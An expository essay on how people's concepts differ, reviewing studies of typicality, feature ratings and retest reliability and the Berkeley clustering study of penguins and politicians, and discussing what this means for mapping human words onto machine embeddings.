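# How Much People's Concepts Differ, and What That Means for Aligning Machine Concepts with Human Ones

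## Concepts, prototypes and how they are compared

People who speak the same language can attach different information to the same word, even a plain one. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked people in the United States many questions such as whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, and they often disagreed. Two people who can both pick out a penguin in photographs may answer differently because one has feathers, a beak and eggs in mind, while the other is thinking of cold seas and swimming.

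When two people's concepts differ, they have different *concept representations*, meaning the information that a person's mind stores and uses for a word or category. Some philosophers would say that the two people share one concept and hold different conceptions of it, but the measurements are the same under either description. These differences matter to anyone building a machine that has to act on people's words, because the builder needs to match the words to whatever the machine has in place of concepts.

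### Intension, extension and prototype

Psychologists describe a concept by its *intension*, the properties a person associates with it, and its *extension*, the things to which it applies. The intension of "bird" includes having feathers, hatching from eggs and having two legs, and its extension includes robins, ostriches and penguins. In the philosophical tradition going back to Gottlob Frege, the intension determines the extension, so the two cannot conflict. *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts* (Hampton, 2020) instead uses both terms for what a person can report about a concept, and these reports can be inconsistent. It cites a 2009 survey in which members of scientific societies for the study of behaviour often gave a definition of "behaviour" that contradicted their own judgements about examples.

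Birds are an unusually tidy category, since every bird has feathers and nothing else does. Most everyday categories are more like games, which Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out have no single property in common, only overlapping resemblances. Psychologists therefore suppose that people carry a *prototype*, a summary of the features that make something a typical member of a category. *Typicality* is how good an example of the category people judge a thing to be. Robins are very typical birds and penguins are not, though both are fully birds. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) ran six experiments to test where typicality comes from. They found that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with other categories.

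*Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) stresses that a prototype describes the middle of a category and leaves its edge vague. People readily agree that an apple is a fruit, but they disagree about avocados, and some change their minds from one week to the next.

### Measuring a concept from outside

Nobody has a complete theory of how minds represent concepts, so researchers have to infer the representation from people's answers.

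One way to compare concepts is to collect similarity judgments. Researchers can ask people which of two animals is more like a third, ask them to rate how alike two things are, or, less directly, count how often people confuse the two. The main attraction of this approach is that researchers don't need to list in advance what matters about penguins. But the philosopher Nelson Goodman objected in 1972 that "A is similar to B" means nothing until someone says in what respect. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, reviewed evidence that judgments do shift with the respect people have in mind. For example, people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the experimenter gave pets as the context than when the experimenter gave no context. Medin and colleagues argued that similarity is still meaningful because the act of comparing two things itself selects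 the respects, in systematic ways that psychologists can study.

Two people could know exactly the same facts about penguins and still judge their similarity to other animals differently, because one compares bodies and the other compares habitats. Marti and colleagues grant that similarity judgments have this limitation, but reply that a difference in judgments still indicates some underlying difference. That seems right if "concept representation" covers the information a mind uses as well as what it stores, since a standing habit of thinking of habitat first is then part of the representation. But similarity judgments alone cannot show whether people differ in what they know or in what they emphasize.

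Feature ratings make the emphasis easier to see. Typically, one group of people lists whatever features come to mind, and a second group rates how well each feature applies to each item (is a penguin "majestic"?) or how important it is to the category. The ratings describe the intension, but only the part covered by the listed features. People also mix features that hold for the whole class, such as having feathers, with features that hold only for typical members, such as flying. Because the features are themselves words, two people who rate a penguin differently on "majestic" may agree about penguins but understand the word differently.

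Yes-or-no membership judgments, such as whether something is a bird, measure a concept's extension. They are easy to collect and come closest to how people use category words in practice. But they are coarse, because two people who both call a penguin a bird may have quite different prototypes of a bird. For biological kinds, membership can also diverge from typicality, because people defer to what they learned from biologists when they decide on membership but rely on resemblance when they judge typicality. Hampton (2024) reports that people find a whale more typical of fish than they find it a member of the fish category, while a seahorse shows the reverse pattern.

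### Telling a different concept from an uncertain answer

Suppose we ask a hundred people whether an avocado is a fruit, and fifty say yes. Everyone might be unsure and guessing, or half might firmly believe that it is a fruit and half that it is not. Only in the second case do people have different concepts of fruit. The first case shows *referential ambiguity*, which is disagreement that arises because the thing lies near a category boundary and is unclear to everyone.

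Asking everybody the same question again separates people who answer at random, who repeat their earlier answer about half the time, from people who are convinced of their answer, who repeat it every time. Researchers therefore compare *within-person reliability*, how often a person gives the same answer when asked again, with *between-person agreement*, how often different people give the same answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and everyone shares a single concept and gives the answer that fits it with probability *p*, and the other answer otherwise. One person's two answers then match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and so do the answers of two different people. So if people share one concept and their answers vary only through random error, reliability and agreement should be equal. When reliability is clearly higher, as in the Berkeley data, where people matched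 themselves 88% of the time and one another 50% of the time, something stable must differ between people. Such stable differences are called *conceptual diversity*.

The inference has weak points. If the second question comes soon after the first, people may remember their earlier answer, which raises reliability without reflecting their concepts. Researchers usually, though not always, leave a week or more between sessions for this reason. People may also differ consistently in how they read the instructions.

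Hampton and Passanisi, in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, checked for the second problem. Students at a Sicilian university rated twelve items for typicality in each of six categories, including sports, fish and tools, and rated twelve features of each category for importance. They repeated both sets of ratings two weeks later. The analysis covers only twenty students, after the researchers dropped others, including five whose answers matched so closely that copying seemed likely. A student's typicality ratings correlated at 0.62 with their own ratings from two weeks earlier, and at 0.37 with another student's. For feature importance, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.32.

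Hampton and Passanisi then measured how similar each pair of students was. Pairs who rated sports alike in the first session tended to do so again in the second. Similarity in one category predicted similarity in another much more weakly, so a general style of answering could not explain most of the agreement. Surprisingly, students who agreed about which sports were typical were no more likely than other pairs to agree about which features of sport were important. The correlation was 0.07, compared with a background level of 0.09 between unrelated categories. Four further samples gave no better evidence of a match. A later study that analysed its data differently did find a link between a person's two kinds of judgement, so they are probably not independent. Still, a researcher who had only the typicality ratings would have concluded that some pairs of students had nearly the same concept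 when their feature ratings were far apart.

### From a machine's numbers to an alignment score

A machine represents a word, sentence or image by an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that the lists for more dissimilar items are further apart. Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two per animal: chicken (1, 1), penguin (3, 2), salmon (4, 6) and whale (7, 5). Chicken and penguin differ by 2 on the first number and 1 on the second, so by Pythagoras the distance between them is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. The distances between all the pairs form a dissimilarity matrix.

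| | chicken | penguin | salmon | whale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | 0 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| penguin | 2.2 | 0 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| salmon | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0 | 3.2 |
| whale | 7.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0 |

In the dissimilarity matrix, the diagonal is all zeros because it compares each animal with itself, and the lower half repeats the upper. Four animals therefore yield six numbers, one for each pair. A *similarity matrix* contains the same information, but higher numbers mean greater similarity.

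Researchers can't directly read the coordinates of a person's concepts, but they can ask people to rate pairs of things. In this example, two imaginary people, Ana and Ben, rate how different the animals in each pair are, from 0 to 10. The ranks in brackets run from most alike to least alike.

| Pair | Machine | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| chicken, penguin | 2.2 (1) | 2 (1) | 7 (4) |
| salmon, whale | 3.2 (2) | 4 (2) | 3 (2) |
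| penguin, salmon | 4.1 (3) | 7 (4) | 4 (3) |
| penguin, whale | 5.0 (4) | 6 (3) | 2 (1) |
| chicken, salmon | 5.8 (5) | 8 (5) | 8 (5) |
| chicken, whale | 7.2 (6) | 9 (6) | 9 (6) |

The last step is to correlate the columns. Spearman's rank correlation is based on the sum of the squared differences *d* between the two ranks of each pair. For six pairs without ties, the formula reduces to 1 − Σ*d*²/35. The machine's and Ana's rankings differ only on two pairs, by one rank each, so their correlation is 1 − 2/35, or 0.94. The correlation is 0.49 between the machine and Ben, and 0.60 between Ana and Ben. These scores measure *representational alignment*, the degree to which two people or systems represent the same items in the same way.

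Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, explain that to compare a brain region with a computer model directly, a researcher would first have to establish which nerve cell corresponds to which unit of the model. Comparing the two tables of distances avoids this step, and a table of human ratings can be compared in the same way. Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend rank correlation when there is no reason to expect a linear relationship between the two sets of distances.

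Goodman's complaint also applies to distance, because someone has to choose how to measure it. *THINGSvision*, a software toolbox for extracting representations from neural networks, offers Euclidean (Pythagorean) distance, cosine distance and others. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers, measured at the origin. Switching to cosine distance makes the penguin more similar to the whale than to the chicken, even though the numbers in the invented embedding stay the same, because the penguin lies less than 2 degrees from the whale and about 11 degrees from the chicken.

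Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, put choices of this sort into a general framework, after finding that cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers kept reinventing one another's methods. In this framework, a study of alignment has five components: the data (here four animal names), the two systems, the measurements taken from each system, the embeddings inferred from those measurements, and the alignment function that computes a score from the embeddings. A researcher may want only to *measure* alignment, to *bridge* the two systems by finding a shared space for their representations, or to *increase* alignment by changing one of the systems.

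They also caution against inferring too much from matching behaviour, because two systems with different representations can give identical answers, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same sorted list by different steps. When the answers differ, the systems must differ in their representations or in the step that turns a representation into an answer.

### What a single mapping would have to do

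A *single mapping* is one fixed correspondence from human words to machine representations, used for every person. Its representation of "penguin" would have to stand in the right relations to those of "chicken", "whale" and the rest for everyone who uses the word. No fixed set of distances can do this for both Ana and Ben, because she places the penguin nearer the chicken and he places it nearer the whale. If the machine ranks the six pairs without ties, its average score against the two of them can be at most 0.86, however good its training. Researchers call the general form of this limit the *noise ceiling*, the best score any model could reach in predicting human answers, given how much those answers vary. Averaging the two people's ratings does not help Ana, because the average puts the penguin at 4 from the whale and 4.5 from the chicken.

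The arithmetic is clear, but whether this is a serious obstacle is much less so. Ana and Ben might agree completely if asked about anatomy and habitat separately, and then a richer mapping that kept the two respects apart could serve them both. If they still disagreed, the machine would need a *person-specific mapping*, a correspondence that changes with the person whose words it is interpreting. For many purposes, it may be enough that both apply the word to the same birds. A good fit on familiar words would not show that a mapping works, since Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible transformation can probably carry one high-dimensional space onto another whatever the two contain. The mapping also has to work on items that were not used to fit it.

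The practical problem is *concept alignment*, which means getting a machine and a person to use matching concepts, as distinct from matching values. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of a coffee-making robot that has to represent what its user cares about, such as the flavour or the cup's distance from obstacles. If the robot's builders choose the wrong features, it can misread the user's guidance, even when the user and the builders want the same cup of coffee. How often that would happen with a single mapping depends on how much people's concepts differ and whether those differences affect how people use words.

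## Early experiments on category membership and typicality

In 1973 the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels that varied in height and width and asked them to name each one. The formula he derived from their answers defines a cup as a round container whose ratio of depth to width is within a certain distance of 1. Each cup-like feature, such as a handle, adds to that distance, so a vessel with more of these features can be wider or deeper and still count as a cup. Marti and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that people placed the boundary between cups and bowls in different places and disagreed more about odd shapes than about typical ones.

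Asking people to name drawings measures the extension of their concept of a cup, but a single round of naming can't distinguish people with a narrower concept from people who are just unsure.

### Asking the same people twice

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked thirty Princeton students whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, then asked them again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The first group agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed with one another about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers. For some items, 47% of the answers went against the majority.

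McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear line between members and non-members. This fuzziness explains why students changed their minds, since bookends could be a doubtful case for everybody. It doesn't explain all of the disagreement between students because, as Hampton and Passanisi point out, students matched their own earlier answers considerably more often than they matched one another's. So the borderline items produced both referential ambiguity and conceptual diversity.

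Hampton later reanalysed the same data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* to see how membership relates to typicality. For most categories, the more typical an item was, the more often students judged it to be a member. So, apart from some biological exceptions like the whale, studies of typicality also give indirect evidence about which items people include in a category.

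### How far typicality ratings agree

Eleanor Rosch reported in 1975 that typicality ratings from different groups of people correlated at over 0.9, which suggested that people hardly differed. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in a 1987 chapter that this figure was misleading, because Rosch had correlated the averages of groups. Averaging cancels out individual differences, so the averages of large groups agree even when individuals differ. If any two people's ratings correlate at *r*, the average ratings of two groups of *n* people correlate at *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.4 and fifteen people in each group, the averages correlate at 0.91.

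Barsalou instead correlated the ratings of every pair of people and took the mean. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) reports that this mean ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 across twenty groups of participants, and that Barsalou was summarizing his own unpublished experiments. Barsalou also had people rate the same items again between an hour and a month later. A blogger's notes on the chapter, *Barsalou* (2012), give the correlation between a person's two sets of ratings as 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and about 0.80 after a week or more.

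These numbers allow a rough estimate of how closely two people's views agree once noise is removed. If each rating combines a stable view with some momentary error, two people with identical stable views would correlate at 0.80, just as one person does on two occasions. Dividing the observed correlations between people, 0.30 to 0.60, by 0.80 gives a correlation of about 0.38 to 0.75 between their stable views. People therefore agree considerably, but much less than they would if they all shared a single prototype.

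When people changed their own ratings, they mostly did so for items of intermediate typicality. Scott thinks the rating scale may be part of the reason, since someone who gives sevens to the best examples and ones to the worst still has several ratings to choose from for the rest. When Barsalou had people rank the items instead, each person was more consistent, and people agreed more with one another.

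The gap between reliability and agreement also appears in tasks other than judging typicality. In two studies published in 1984, Bellezza asked people to list the members of a category, or to define it, and asked again a week later. Hampton and Passanisi used rankings instead of ratings in one of their experiments, so that people could not differ merely in how they used the scale.

| Experiment | What people did | Aspect of the concept | Same person, two occasions | Two different people |
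|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barsalou | judged typicality | typicality | 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Bellezza | listed members | extension | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Bellezza | gave definitions | intension | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Hampton and Passanisi | ranked items by typicality | typicality | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Hampton and Passanisi | ranked features by importance | intension | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The figures are best compared within a row, because the tasks and materials differ between rows. In every row, people agree with themselves more than with others.

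### Assembled afresh, or stored

Barsalou took the variability as evidence that people don't keep fixed concepts. He called concepts "temporary constructs in working memory that are tailored to current situations". On this view, a person knows many things about birds and, when a question comes up, builds a concept of a bird from the ones that are relevant.

Barsalou based his case on the effects of context as well as on retests. In a 1983 experiment by Roth and Shoben, people who read that two secretaries gossiped over a beverage during their midmorning break rated coffee and tea as much more typical beverages than people who hadn't read the sentence. In Barsalou's work, American students judged robins and sparrows to be typical birds from an American point of view, and swans and peacocks to be typical from a Chinese one. Scott objects that these people may have been rating a narrower concept,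 such as "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning", which someone can form on the spot without changing their concept of a beverage.

James Hampton drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the retest figures. In his chapter of *Shifting Concepts*, edited by Marques and Wikforss (2020), he proposes that each person has a stable version of the prototype that belongs to their own way of speaking, which he calls an "idio-prototype". He allows that how people interpret instructions may explain some of the gap between reliability and agreement, but he thinks the gap is too large and too consistent across tasks to be explained by that alone. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, have since tried to measure how personal these prototypes are.

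The retest figures can't show whether people store prototypes or assemble concepts as needed, because someone who assembles a concept of sport afresh each time, from the same memories and with the same questionnaire, will probably assemble much the same one. A better test would have the same people give ratings in different situations. If people have stored prototypes, a person's ratings in the new situation should still be closer to their own earlier ratings than to anyone else's. If ratings depend mostly on the situation, two people in the same situation should agree with each other more than either agrees with their own ratings from the other situation.

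Scott had 32 students rate items in the usual booklets, where all the items from a category appear together on a page and a reader can work out from the list what the experimenter means by "animal". Another 31 students saw the items one at a time on a screen, with ten categories mixed at random, so that on average nine unrelated items separated two from the same category. Scott concluded that concepts are more stable than Barsalou claimed. But because different students took part in each condition, the comparison tests whether a group's average stays the same when the setting changes, which it could do even if each person's own pattern of ratings changed.

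Hampton and Passanisi retested the same students, reversing the order of the two tasks and of the items in the second session. The students' ratings still matched their own earlier ratings much better than other students' ratings. This favours Hampton's view, although reordering the tasks and items is a much milder change than asking people to judge from a Chinese point of view.

Both accounts could be partly right if people differ in what they know about birds and the occasion determines how much of that knowledge they use. Someone fitting a machine's representations to a particular person could fit the mapping once if that person relied on a stored prototype, but the machine would also have to take account of the situation if the person assembled the concept for each occasion.

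### Different boundaries or different orderings

If people have idio-prototypes, one person's may simply be broader than another's. Ana might count more activities as sports than Ben does but agree with him about which are the better candidates. Steven Verheyen, Hampton and Gert Storms built a model on this assumption in 2010. Each item has a degree of membership *m*, and each person's category has a breadth *b*. The probability of a "yes" rises with both along an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is 1/(1 + e^−(*m* + *b*)). A larger *b* raises that probability for every item but leaves the items in the same order.

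In 2013 Verheyen and Storms tested whether one ordering was enough. For five of the eight categories they studied, the model fitted better when they divided people into two or more groups and gave each group its own values of *m*. For sports, members of one group accepted darts, chess and billiards about four times in five but hiking only two times in five, while another group did the opposite. A difference in breadth can't explain this, because a single ordering can't place darts both above and below hiking.

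This analysis identifies systematic differences without a retest. People who wavered independently on each item would not accept darts, chess and billiards together while rejecting hiking. But the groupings alone don't show how long the differences last, since someone who had watched darts the evening before might fall into a different group a month later.

### Whether a person's features predict their categories

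The two groups may differ because one thinks of sport as skill and the other as physical effort. Verheyen and Storms couldn't check this because they had no record of which features each person considered important. Hampton and Passanisi looked for a link between the features people consider important and how they judge category membership, but found no good evidence of one, as the previous section described.

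The researchers may have got this result because they chose the wrong features. They checked this against an existing set of ratings and found that the more of their twelve features an item had, the more typical it was, with an average correlation of 0.80. Using the full lists of 29 to 39 features raised the correlation only to 0.82. At the group level, the features predicted typicality very well.

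Noise might also explain the low correlation. In their first sample, the similarity between pairs of students correlated at only about 0.3 from one session to the next. A rough correction for this unreliability suggests that, with the two sessions averaged, even a perfect match between typicality and features would have produced a correlation of only about 0.45. The observed correlation of 0.07 is far lower, so a strong link seems unlikely, though twenty students are too few to rule out a weak one.

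Later work found a weak link between similarity in typicality judgments and similarity in feature judgments. Hampton and Passanisi gave 188 students the typicality and feature tasks for sports back to back, and did the same for fish. With ordinary instructions, the correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.25 for sports and 0.29 for fish, compared with 0.16 across the two categories. Strangely, telling students to connect the two tasks lowered the correlation for sports to 0.03.

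In all these experiments, the students judged features the researchers supplied. Djalal, Heyman, Storms and Hampton (2018) instead asked people to list their own, as if explaining the word to someone who didn't understand it, and then to click on the pictures that belonged in the category. Comparing pairs of people again gave correlations close to zero. The researchers then tried to predict each person's choices from the features that person had listed and, separately, from the features only others had listed. A person's own features carried more weight in predicting their own choices than in predicting other people's. This pattern held in over 98% of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data.

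A person's own list of features predicts which examples they include in a category, but only slightly better than other people's lists do. Hampton's preferred explanation for the earlier failures is that comparing pairs of people is too insensitive. He also speculates that people judge examples by a quick sense of resemblance and judge features by recalling what they have heard or read about sport. If so, asking a user to define "sport" would give a machine little information about whether that user counts darts as a sport.

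### Why psychologists kept averaging

Most research on concepts still used group averages after these results, for decent reasons. Average typicality ratings are stable and predict how individuals perform on many other tasks. Scott defends the practice by arguing that experimental psychology measures tendencies across large groups, so disagreement between participants is neither unusual nor troubling.

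Some psychologists were also studying the shared concept itself. Hampton's *Concepts in human adults* describes a research programme that would ask a random sample of competent English speakers everything they know about cats, and take the information most of them share as the group's concept of a cat. On that definition, one person's unusual views about cats are eccentricities, and averaging is a sensible way to set them aside. Averaging is much less sensible when the aim is to interpret what one particular person means.

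In 1963, before any of the experiments above, Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick warned against averaging people's judgments in multidimensional scaling, which turns judgments of how different things are into a map where more dissimilar things lie further apart. Researchers usually drew one map from everyone's averaged judgments. Tucker and Messick objected that the "average person" behind such a map may not resemble any participant, and they developed an analysis that recovered distinct and consistent viewpoints from the individual judgments. Later studies established that people's concepts differ, but Marti and colleagues found that none had estimated how many variants of a concept a population contains. Their own later estimate was ten to thirty or more for common nouns.

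## The Berkeley study of penguins and politicians

Counting the variants of a concept requires a rule for when two people's answers differ enough to count as two concepts. *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with colour. One person's concept of blue might centre on light with a wavelength of 470 nanometres and another's on 480, and it isn't obvious whether they have two concepts of blue or one. The researchers used a statistical model that groups people by their answers and allows for how consistently people answer.

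They first tried it on borderline cases. They recruited 104 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half classified cases under ten common nouns and half under ten political words. They had to say, for example, whether dusk is day or night, and whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child. Each case came up twice, the second time in slightly different words. The researchers dropped nine people who gave matching answers no more than 70% of the time, and two who always made the same guess about how many others would agree with them. The rest gave matching answers 86% of the time. The model's estimate was about five concepts per word, for nouns and political words alike.

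The researchers chose the cases to provoke disagreement, so this result couldn't show how much people differ over ordinary ones. Their 2023 study, with Shengyi Wu, used familiar animals and compared them with politicians, whom they expected people to disagree about more.

### The two experiments

In the first experiment, 1,799 people in the United States compared either animals or politicians. The animals were a finch, a robin, a chicken, an eagle, an ostrich, a penguin, a salmon, a seal, a dolphin and a whale. The politicians ranged from Abraham Lincoln to Joe Biden. Each person was assigned one target word, so about ninety people judged each word. Someone assigned "penguin" saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals and chose the animal in each pair that was more like a penguin. Each pair appeared twice, and each time the person also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same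 answer.

In the second experiment, which used features, sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals or the politicians, and Marti and colleagues kept 105 for each set. Another 1,000 people then answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Each person judged two animals or two politicians on all 105 adjectives twice, for a total of 420 questions. Their two answers to a question matched 86% of the time, compared with 88% in the first experiment.

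### Sorting people into clusters

For each word in the first experiment, the researchers wrote each person's 36 answers as a list of zeros and ones, using only the first answer to each question. They then looked for the best way to sort the ninety or so people into clusters. Putting everyone in one cluster is simple but predicts their answers badly if they disagree, while giving each person a separate cluster fits the answers perfectly but explains nothing. The model balances simplicity against fit by multiplying a *prior*, the probability of a grouping before anyone looks at the answers, by a *likelihood*, the probability of the answers if that grouping is correct.

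Statisticians call this prior a Chinese restaurant process, after an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables. The first customer sits anywhere. Each later customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with probability proportional to a constant, θ. Marti and colleagues set θ to 1, so the second customer joins the first with probability 1/2. If they sit together, the third joins them with probability 2/3. Three people therefore all share a table with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and sit at three separate tables with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. That leaves 1/2 for a table of two and a table of one. For *n* people in *k* clusters of sizes *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the general formula with θ = 1 is

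(*x*₁ − 1)! × … × (*x*ₖ − 1)! / *n*!

This prior favours a few large clusters over many small ones, but it doesn't favour a single cluster much. With ninety people, the probability that they all share one table is only 1/90, and the average number of tables is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/90, or about 5.1. The model would therefore average about five clusters even without data. In the 2019 study, with fewer than fifty people per word, the prior's average was about 4.4, which is uncomfortably close to the study's result of five clusters.

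The researchers also ran both analyses with a different prior, which gives every possible grouping the same probability. There are many more ways to divide people into lots of groups than into a few, so this prior alone would produce more than twenty clusters among ninety people. But the 2019 estimate rose only from five to seven, and the 2023 estimates stayed in a similar range, so the results depend mostly on the participants' answers rather than the choice of prior.

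The likelihood depends on how much members of a cluster may disagree. For each question, the members of a cluster share an unknown probability *p* of choosing the first answer, drawn from a Beta distribution with both parameters set to α. When α is small, *p* is usually close to 0 or 1, so members mostly answer alike. If *a* members chose the first answer and *b* chose the second, averaging over all values of *p* gives their answers a probability of B(*a* + α, *b* + α) / B(α, α), where B is the beta function. This is a Beta-Binomial likelihood. Multiplying these probabilities over all questions and clusters gives the likelihood of the whole grouping.

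Two members of the same cluster give the same answer with probability (1 + α)/(1 + 2α). Marti and colleagues chose α to make this 0.88, the rate at which people repeated their own answers. This gives α = 0.158, which they rounded to 0.16. So the model treats people as sharing a concept if they agree with each other about as often as a person agrees with themselves.

If two people share a cluster, the probability that both choose the first answer to a question is 0.44. If they don't, it is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. Each match therefore multiplies the odds that they share a cluster by 1.76. Each mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.24, because a particular mismatch has probability 0.06 within a cluster and 0.25 between clusters. The prior odds for two people are even, so the result depends only on their answers to the 36 questions. With 26 matches, the odds are 1.6 to 1 that they share a cluster. With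 25, the odds are more than 4 to 1 that they don't.

Ninety people can be grouped in too many ways to check them all, so the researchers used a Gibbs sampler, a procedure that moves between groupings at random and visits probable ones more often. It starts with everybody in one cluster, then reassigns one person at a time to an existing cluster or a new one, with a probability that depends on the cluster's size and how well the person's answers fit it. The researchers ran 500 passes through all the participants, discarded the first 100, and counted the clusters in the remaining 400.

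### Estimating the variants outside the sample

A sample of ninety people will probably miss some rare variants of a concept. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest. If they have caught many species only once, there are probably others they haven't caught at all. Marti and colleagues applied an ecological estimator to the most probable grouping, treating each cluster as a species.

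Suppose the model finds *S* = 8 clusters among *n* = 100 people. Three clusters contain one person each, so *f*₁ = 3. One cluster contains two people, one contains three and one contains four, so *f*₂ = *f*₃ = *f*₄ = 1. The remaining 88 people are in two large clusters. The first step of the estimate is

*S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 8 + 0.99 × 9/2 ≈ 12.5.

A correction then uses the clusters of three and four people:

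((*n* − 3)/*n*) × (*f*₃/(4*f*₄)) × (*f*₁ − ((*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1)) × *f*₂*f*₃/(2*f*₄)) = 0.97 × 0.25 × 2.51 ≈ 0.6.

If the last bracket is negative, the correction is zero. In this example, the estimate rises to 13.1 variants in the population, including five that nobody in the sample holds.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of people who are alone in their clusters, because the formula squares that number. Three people in the sample of a hundred were alone. If one of them had given slightly different answers and joined a large cluster, the estimate would have fallen from 13.1 concepts to 9.3.

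This is worrying because a person alone in a cluster may just have been careless. Someone who clicks at random will match a cluster's usual answers on about 18 of the 36 questions, which is far too few to join it. The 2023 study excluded nobody, and its average repeat rate of 88% doesn't rule out careless participants. The average would be the same if nine people in ten repeated their answers 92% of the time and the tenth clicked at random. That is plausible, since nine of the 104 people in the 2019 study, recruited through the same website, fell at or below the 70% cut-off.

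### How many variants there were

In the first experiment, Marti and colleagues found between 5 and 13 clusters for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The feature experiment gave similar numbers. They combined these counts with the population estimates, which varied widely from word to word, to reach their main conclusion that common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

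Martí's doctoral dissertation, *Certainty and the Source of Misinformed Beliefs* (2021), presents an earlier analysis of the same experiments that used the same prior and the same α but wrote the likelihood differently. Comparing the two analyses gives some idea of how much these numbers depend on the method.

| | 2021 analysis | 2023 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters per animal, from similarity | 4 to 10 | 5 to 13 |
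| Clusters per politician, from similarity | 7 to 12 | 9 to 19 |
| Clusters per animal, from features | 5 to 8 | 6 to 11 |
| Clusters per politician, from features | 6 to 11 | 6 to 16 |
| Population estimate, from similarity | 10 to 20 | 6 to 50 |
| Population estimate, from features | 8 to 30 | 6 to 66 |
| Chance that two people share a cluster, animals | 25 to 50% | 14 to 70% |
| Chance that two people share a cluster, politicians | 10 to 30% | 13 to 33% |

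Both analyses found several clusters for every word, but the upper population estimates more than doubled in the later one. Martí and colleagues therefore changed their range from 10–20 variants in a 2021 preprint to 10–30 in the published paper. Martí also wrote in 2021 that animals and politicians had roughly the same number of variants, but in the published paper they concluded that politicians have more.

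How people are spread among the variants of a concept matters more than the number of variants. If nine in ten people shared one concept of a penguin, a dozen variants among the rest would hardly matter to anyone building a machine. The chance that two people share a cluster is more informative than the number of variants, and a few people with unusual concepts hardly affect it. This chance, *P*, is the sum of the squares of the clusters' shares of the population, so the largest cluster's share must be between *P* and √*P*.

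The largest cluster therefore contains between 70% and 84% of people for the most widely shared animal concept, where *P* is 70%, and between 14% and 37% for the least shared. A single mapping designed to reproduce one cluster's answers would suit most people for some animals and only a minority for others. For politicians, it could suit at most 57% of people, even for the most widely shared concept.

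Marti and colleagues also tried to show that the two experiments agree word by word. They compared the number of clusters for each word in the two experiments and found a cosine similarity of 0.92. But any two lists of positive numbers have a high cosine similarity if all the numbers are of roughly the same size. The lists 6, 9, 12 and 12, 9, 6 run in opposite orders and still score 0.86. The feature experiment does support the finding that there are several clusters for each word, but the similarity score doesn't show that the same words have the most clusters in both experiments.

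### Figures that do not fit together

The paper puts the average agreement between two people at 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%, and takes this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as agree. That can't be right if the figures are simply how often two people give the same answer. If a share *q* of people choose the first of two answers, two people match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is at least 1/2. In a sample of ninety people it can fall to 49.4%, because nobody is paired with themselves, but it can't reach 33%.

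Even the average of 50% is implausible as a rate of matching answers, because people would have to split almost evenly on practically every question, including whether a finch is more like a robin or a whale. Yet Marti and colleagues report that 80% to 100% of people gave the same answer to some questions. For an animal whose largest cluster contains at least 70% of people, two people should match on roughly three quarters of the questions, well above the reported maximum of 62%.

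The figures may instead be correlations, or scores corrected for the agreement expected from guessing, since either could be as low as 33%. But then 50% would not mean that people are as likely to disagree as agree. The researchers don't explain in the body of the paper how they calculated the figure. The true rate of matching answers is probably well above 50%. It must also be well below the 88% rate at which people matched their own answers, because otherwise the model would have put nearly everyone in the same cluster.

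Celeste Kidd, the study's senior author, told a reporter that two random people have about a 12% chance of sharing a concept of a penguin, according to Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*. The lowest figure for any animal is 14% in the paper and 25% in the dissertation. Kidd may have used another run of the model. She may also have used the feature experiment, since her example was that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy. Neither the article nor the body of the paper explains the difference. The gap between 12% and 14% matters little in practice, but 25% would be a substantially different result.

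A third discrepancy is in the probability that a word has only one concept in the population. Marti and colleagues put it near zero for every word. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024), which reused the task to test language models, attributes quite different human results to the same study. It gives a probability of 0.43 that an animal word has more than one concept, and 0.69 for a politician. Either at least one of the papers is mistaken or the two describe different quantities.

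### Whether a cluster is a concept

The model sorts lists of zeros and ones, with no information about what the questions mean. Whether a cluster should be called a concept depends on why its members answered alike.

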